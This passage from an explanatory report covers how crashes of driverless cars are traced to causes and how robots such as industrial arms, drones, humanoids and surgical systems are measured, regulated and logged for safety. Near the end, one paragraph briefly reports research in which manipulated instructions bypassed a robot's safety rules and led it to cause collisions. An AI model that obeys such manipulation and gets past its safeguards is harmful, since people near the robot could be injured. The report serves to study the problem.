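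*Practical Causal Models for Cyber-Physical Systems* describes another method, which builds Halpern-Pearl models from fault trees (diagrams of how component failures can combine into an accident) and from similar diagrams of deliberate attacks. This makes good use of what engineers already know, and the models can include a broken sensor or a hacked radio link as well as things on the road. But somebody has to draw the diagrams first, so the method is weakest for combinations that nobody foresaw.

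Elimelech and colleagues also cite a method for finding causes in the machine's internal signals, such as the battery level. Engineers can use it to learn which signal mattered and when. The switches can't show when an obstacle mattered, because each obstacle is either present for the whole run or absent.

That method's own example shows how much depends on the engineer's choices. A car drives at 10 metres per second towards a stationary pedestrian. Its lidar normally sees 20 metres ahead, but only 10 when the battery is low, and the car hits him. The low battery looks like the culprit. With a braking coefficient of 0.2, however, the car needs

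$$\frac{10^2}{2 \times 0.2 \times 9.8} \approx 25.5 \text{ metres}$$

to stop, so it would have hit him with a full battery too. Better brakes would have prevented the crash. Whether the lidar's range is also a cause depends on which alternatives the engineer allows. If 20 metres is the maximum, it isn't a cause, but if the engineer is willing to consider a lidar that sees 30 metres, it is.

Other researchers have a program learn a causal model from many simulated runs, then use the model to explain failures. A learned model can apply to new scenes, whereas a set of switches has to be rebuilt for each crash. But the program can learn about a failure only if the runs contain enough examples of it, which is a problem when the failure is very rare. Actual causality needs only one crash and a simulator that can reproduce it.

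### From a simulated track to a street

Nobody has yet shown that the switches work outside a simulator. The King's and Rice experiments use only simulated crashes, and the cars are research models whose controllers fail often enough to produce hundreds of them, so none is a rare fatal failure of a car that normally drives well.

The method also treats every obstacle as independent of the others. In the street scene with the fallen carpet, the man and the carpet would each have a switch. When the computer removes the carpet, it leaves the man crouching in the road. If the car still misclassifies him as debris, the output will be that the carpet made no difference. In reality, he would have stayed on the pavement without the carpet. A fuller causal model could include an equation that puts him in the road only if the carpet is there, but someone would have to write such an equation for every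 vehicle and person that reacts to something else.

In these simulations the same scene always gives the same result, so each combination needs only one run. On a real street, removing a parked van might lower the chance of a crash from 90% to 30%, so a single run without the van could easily mislead. Running each combination twenty times would increase the guided search from 399 runs to about 8,000. *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems* (2025) extends the search for causes to systems with random behaviour, but the simulations would still take more computation.

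Even a perfect answer would not identify the faults in the car's software, because the switches control only things outside the car. Applied to the Tempe crash, the method might show that the SUV would have braked for Herzberg if she hadn't been pushing a bicycle. That would be a valuable clue to the software's trouble with labelling her. It would not show that the software discarded her earlier positions whenever the label changed, or that it waited a second before braking. Engineers found those faults by examining the software and its logs.

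## Do the same difficulties hold for robots other than cars?

Between 1992 and 2017, at least 41 people in the United States died in workplace accidents involving robots. That is fewer than two a year, but it doesn't show how dangerous the robots were, because the records don't include how many hours people spent near them. Operators of driverless fleets record the miles driven, so deaths and injuries can be calculated per mile. For most other robots, there is only a short list of deaths and injuries, with no measure of use from which to calculate a rate.

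### Industrial arms

In *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Layne (2023) searched official descriptions of fatal accidents for words such as "robot" and "driverless", then checked that each case involved a robot. Of the 41 robots involved, 34 were stationary. At least 24 of the deaths happened during maintenance, when workers have to get close to the machine.

In 1984, a worker entered the enclosure of a die-casting robot without shutting off the power, and the robot's arm struck and killed the worker. Investigators thought the barrier was probably better at preventing accidental entry than deliberate entry (CDC, 1985). They also thought nobody on the site had recognised that the robot could trap a person against a fixed pole. An ordinary industrial robot repeats its programmed movement whether or not somebody is in the way, so the accident didn't require a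 rare perception error like those of driverless cars.

Even the number of deaths is uncertain. EHS Today, a trade magazine, reported an earlier official count of at least 61 for 1992 to 2015, a shorter period than Layne's. Layne believes the newer count is too low, because some descriptions may not have contained any of the search words. According to CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*, there are no standard codes for robot injuries, and injury databases don't record in detail how the injuries happened.

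Nineteen of the deaths occurred in the first 13 years and 22 in the next 13. Meanwhile, the number of industrial robots installed worldwide each year rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. This suggests that each robot became less dangerous, but the comparison is between American deaths and worldwide installations, and it doesn't account for how many people worked near the robots.

If 10,000 Americans maintained robots full-time, the 24 maintenance deaths would amount to about nine per 100,000 workers a year, roughly twice the fatal injury rate for all American workers. With 100,000 workers, the rate would be 0.9, and the job would look unusually safe.

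### Delivery robots, drones and humanoids

The other seven deaths involved mobile robots. In one case, a laser-guided forklift restarted and crushed a worker who was trying to remove debris from it.

A delivery robot might kill someone by tripping them or forcing them into traffic, and a drone might lose power and fall on someone. Layne's count would miss most such deaths, because it covers only work-related deaths and its search terms didn't include "drone". Operators presumably know how far their machines travel, so if someone counted the deaths consistently, a death rate should be easier to calculate than it is for industrial arms. Layne cites research showing that most risk assessments for drones have used data from crewed aircraft, which are a poor guide to the risks of small machines flying over gardens.

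Evidence on humanoids comes mainly from the news. The OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026) reports that a Unitree humanoid kicked a five-year-old girl in the face during a martial arts demonstration at a Chinese museum, and that she lost four teeth. The OECD's incident monitor uses AI to summarise press reports. In June 2026, another humanoid kicked a boy at a show in Xinjiang, apparently without serious harm. The AI Incident Database notes that the exact cause was not established.

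Companies publish how many humanoid robots they ship more readily than how many hours the robots work. Figure AI and Agility Robotics, two well-funded American makers, each shipped about 150 in a year, according to a rival's prospectus cited in Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026). If 150 robots each worked 2,000 hours a year, they would work 300,000 hours a year in total. The EU's target for automated vehicles is one death per 10 million hours. By the $3/n$ rule, the robots would need a century to show that they met this target, because they would have to work 30 million hours without a death.

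### Surgical robots

Surgical robots have much better records. In *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016) analysed 10,624 reports to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from 2000 to 2013. The reports included 144 deaths and 1,391 injuries. American surgeons performed about 1.75 million robotic procedures in that period, so there were about eight reported deaths per 100,000 procedures.

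Most of these deaths probably had little to do with the robot. A surgeon controls the da Vinci, the dominant surgical robot, which converts the surgeon's hand movements into movements of small instruments inside the patient. Only five of the 144 deaths were in reports of a technical malfunction. In a closer review of 86 deaths, half of the reports attributed the death to the inherent risks of surgery, and 27 gave no cause.

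The robot can still do harm directly. In 1,078 reports, an instrument operated in an unintended way, for example by moving without the surgeon's command or failing to respond. These reports included 52 injuries and two deaths. The true numbers are probably higher, since hospitals' own studies found malfunctions in about 3% of procedures, six times the rate in the FDA data.

*Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* (Keenan, Kavanagh and colleagues, 2026) reports that no single source records harm per hour of robotic surgery. It assumes that a routine procedure takes 2.5 hours at the controls. If all 1.75 million procedures took that long, there was one reported death for every 30,000 hours. American road traffic, at an average of 30 miles an hour, has one death for every three million hours of driving. The surgical rate is 100 times as high, but the difference can't all be attributed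 to the robot, because its patients are ill and having an operation.

A fairer benchmark is the same operation without a robot. Keenan and colleagues give complication rates for prostate removal of 7.8% with a robot, 11.1% with ordinary keyhole surgery and 17.9% with open surgery. The robot has the lowest rate, though this may partly reflect which patients surgeons choose for each method. The comparison also covers only one operation, and common complications are a poor guide to rare fatal malfunctions. In *20 Million Patients Benefit from da Vinci Surgery Globally* (2026), Intuitive, which makes the da Vinci, reports more than 3.1 million procedures in 2025 alone. That is enough to study very rare failures if hospitals report them properly.

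Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, in *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?*, compared machines by failures per mission, where a mission was a drive for a car, an operation for a surgical robot and a flight for an aeroplane. Early self-driving test cars with safety drivers did 2.5 times better than surgical robots and about four times worse than aeroplanes. The ranking reflects the difficulty of these jobs as well as the reliability of the machines.

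### Fences and force limits

The traditional way to make a robot safe is to keep people away from it. A fence surrounds the arm, and opening the gate cuts the power. Like a narrow operational design domain for a car, this removes many hazards without anyone having to predict what the machine might do wrong. The protection fails when someone has to go inside while the power is on. At Tesla's Texas factory in 2021, an engineer working on three robots didn't realise that one was still running. It pinned the engineer against a surface and drew blood before a colleague pressed an emergency stop, according to unnamed witnesses whose account Fortune (2023) relayed.

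Collaborative robots work beside people without a fence. Their designers limit speed and force so that a collision shouldn't cause serious injury. This suits a small arm that hands over screws, but not a robot that lifts patients. Lifting an 80 kg patient takes nearly 800 newtons, so a robot limited to, say, 150 newtons couldn't do it, and with a higher limit the robot could crush the patient.

Speed limits don't help much when a robot can fall over, either. An arm with 20 kg of moving parts travelling at 0.25 metres per second has a kinetic energy of

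$$\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2 = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 20 \times 0.25^2 \approx 0.6 \text{ joules}$$

If a 50 kg humanoid falls and its centre of mass drops by 0.7 metres, it releases

$$mgh = 50 \times 9.8 \times 0.7 \approx 340 \text{ joules}$$

That is over 500 times as much, even if the robot was standing still before it fell. Not all of this energy would go into a person underneath, but making the robot walk slowly would hardly reduce it.

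### When stopping isn't safe

A driverless car that detects a fault can usually stop, although stopping on a freeway may be dangerous. A humanoid robot needs power to stay upright, so cutting the power makes it fall.

During a test in China, a Unitree H1 humanoid began moving violently near an engineer and knocked over the computer that controlled it. The likely cause was badly tuned software that was trying to rebalance the robot, according to OECD's *Unitree H1 Malfunction* (2025). Only a complete power shutdown ended the danger. Cutting the power could make the robot fall, which was presumably the lesser risk there but wouldn't be if it were carrying a patient downstairs.

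Drones that lose power fall. A surgical robot can often hold still, but somebody has to finish the operation. In 7.3% of the reports that Alemzadeh and colleagues studied, the surgeons switched to a non-robotic method. Designers of such machines therefore have to plan a safe response for each stage of a task, but a rare failure can occur at a stage with no good response.

### What the standards cover

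The main international safety standards divide robots by type and place of use. ISO 10218, whose first part ISO (2025) revised in February 2025, covers industrial robots but not the added risks of robots that move around. ISO 13482 covers personal care robots outside industry, and another standard covers driverless industrial trucks. According to a proposal to ISO, there was no suitable standard for two-legged robots in factories, although some companies were already using self-balancing machines.

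ISO is drafting one, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to keep their balance. It applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it wouldn't have covered the museum where the humanoid kicked the girl. Novanta, a supplier involved in the work, says drafting began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable. On that schedule, the standard would be ready in mid-2028.

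These standards are meant to prevent injuries, not to help investigators afterwards. ISO's public summary of the draft standard for self-balancing robots lists many hazards and exclusions but doesn't mention data logging.

### A flight recorder for robots

In one factory accident, a robot entered a woman's work area, and colleagues found her only afterward. A lawsuit claimed that several safety mechanisms had failed, but ISHN, a workplace safety magazine, reported that it was unclear how the robot got there. A record of the robot's movements and the state of each safety gate might have shown how it got in.

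*The case for an ethical black box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) proposed that every robot carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, which would continuously store sensor data and relevant information about the robot's internal state. Winfield later argued on Robohub that robot accidents would be "more or less impossible" to investigate without one. That claim is too strong for a fixed robot arm, since the investigators in 1984 learned a lot from the layout of the enclosure. It is more convincing for a robot whose software chooses a new movement each time.

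A recorder would not settle every question. One FDA report that Alemzadeh and colleagues examined describes an injury during robotic chest surgery. An electronic component failed and caused an error the system couldn't recover from. The surgeon then operated the camera by hand instead of switching to a non-robotic method. The operation became very long, the patient's body lost the carbon dioxide that surgeons pump in to make room for their instruments, and the patient was injured.

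Alemzadeh and colleagues reconstructed this sequence from a short written report and also identified poor training and troubleshooting as causes. But they could say only that the surgeon's decision was "possibly" ineffective. They recommend better logging, which could record the exact time of each error and movement, but no one could tell from a log whether the patient would have escaped injury if the surgeon had switched methods.

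Developers already want detailed records for their own use. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) recommends logging a humanoid's sensor data, joint positions and control variables throughout each run so that engineers can replay a failure. As with driverless cars, outsiders might still have to rely on the company for access to the records.

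The EU's AI Act partly requires a recorder. Makers of high-risk AI systems must build in automatic event logging throughout the system's lifetime, with enough detail to reconstruct how the system worked, according to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026). They must also report serious incidents. These duties take effect in stages and don't apply to every robot. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, call the overlap between the Act and the EU's machinery rules confusing. They want standards to require black boxes that store a robot's sensor data and, if possible, its reasoning.

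*AUDITA* (2026) goes further and proposes a certified record that would also determine how much each machine or company contributed to an accident. That would help courts and insurers, but the division of responsibility would still depend on the rule used to define a cause.

### Robots run by large learned models

Some of the newest robots run on vision-language-action models, neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. These models can attempt tasks that nobody programmed step by step, but they may also make the cause of an accident harder to find. Uber's log recorded the software's changing labels for Elaine Herzberg, but a network that goes directly from images to movements may have no labels to record. Investigators might know that a robot squeezed someone's hand but not whether it mistook the hand for a package. A model's written reasoning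 could help, but it isn't always a reliable account of what produced the movement.

There is little evidence on how often these robots fail dangerously. *An Empirical Study on Embodied Artificial Intelligence Robot (EAIR) Software Bugs* (2025) examined bugs in software for robots controlled by AI agents. Most were errors in functions specific to such robots, such as perceiving their surroundings or learning behaviour from them. The study also identified eight causes unique to these systems, mostly involving the AI's reasoning and decisions. These findings show developers where to look for bugs, but they don't measure how often the robots injure people.

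In a larger demonstration, Figure AI live-streamed its humanoids sorting more than 10,000 packages. The robots sometimes paused because of errors, and nobody reported any harm, according to OECD's *AI-Powered Humanoid Robots Spark Job Loss Concerns in US Logistics Warehouses* (2026). Even if people had been within reach the whole time, the $3/n$ rule would only put the injury rate below about one per 3,300 packages, which is less than three hours' work at three seconds a package. If nobody was within reach, the demonstration provides no evidence about injuries to people.

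These robots also have a weakness that miles or hours of ordinary use can't measure. Perlo and colleagues cite research in which people used manipulated instructions to bypass a robot's safety rules and make it act harmfully, including by deliberately causing collisions. An attacker can search for a failure that would almost never happen by chance and then repeat it, so the Poisson calculation no longer applies.

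### More tasks, less evidence for each

Driverless taxis all do much the same job, and millions of people do it too, so police records provide a human benchmark. A home robot might cook, clean and help someone out of bed. If it split its time equally among 500 tasks, a fleet with 30 million hours of experience would have only 60,000 hours on each. Hardly any figures exist for how often people injure someone else while doing most of these tasks.

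Testing is also harder. The gap between a car and an obstacle is a convenient score for falsification, but a robot that washes a patient has to touch the patient, and a small change in pressure or position may turn help into injury. The simulator therefore has to reproduce how skin, joints and clothing respond, which is much harder than calculating whether two vehicles overlap.

The danger of shared software also applies to other robots, but a shared repair helps less when the robots have different bodies. *Data Standards for Humanoid Robotics* (2026) argues that engineers can't reliably reuse even a million recorded movements on another robot unless they have a description of the body that made them. A recording of one robot dropping a patient might therefore be of little use to a company whose robot has longer arms or a different grip.
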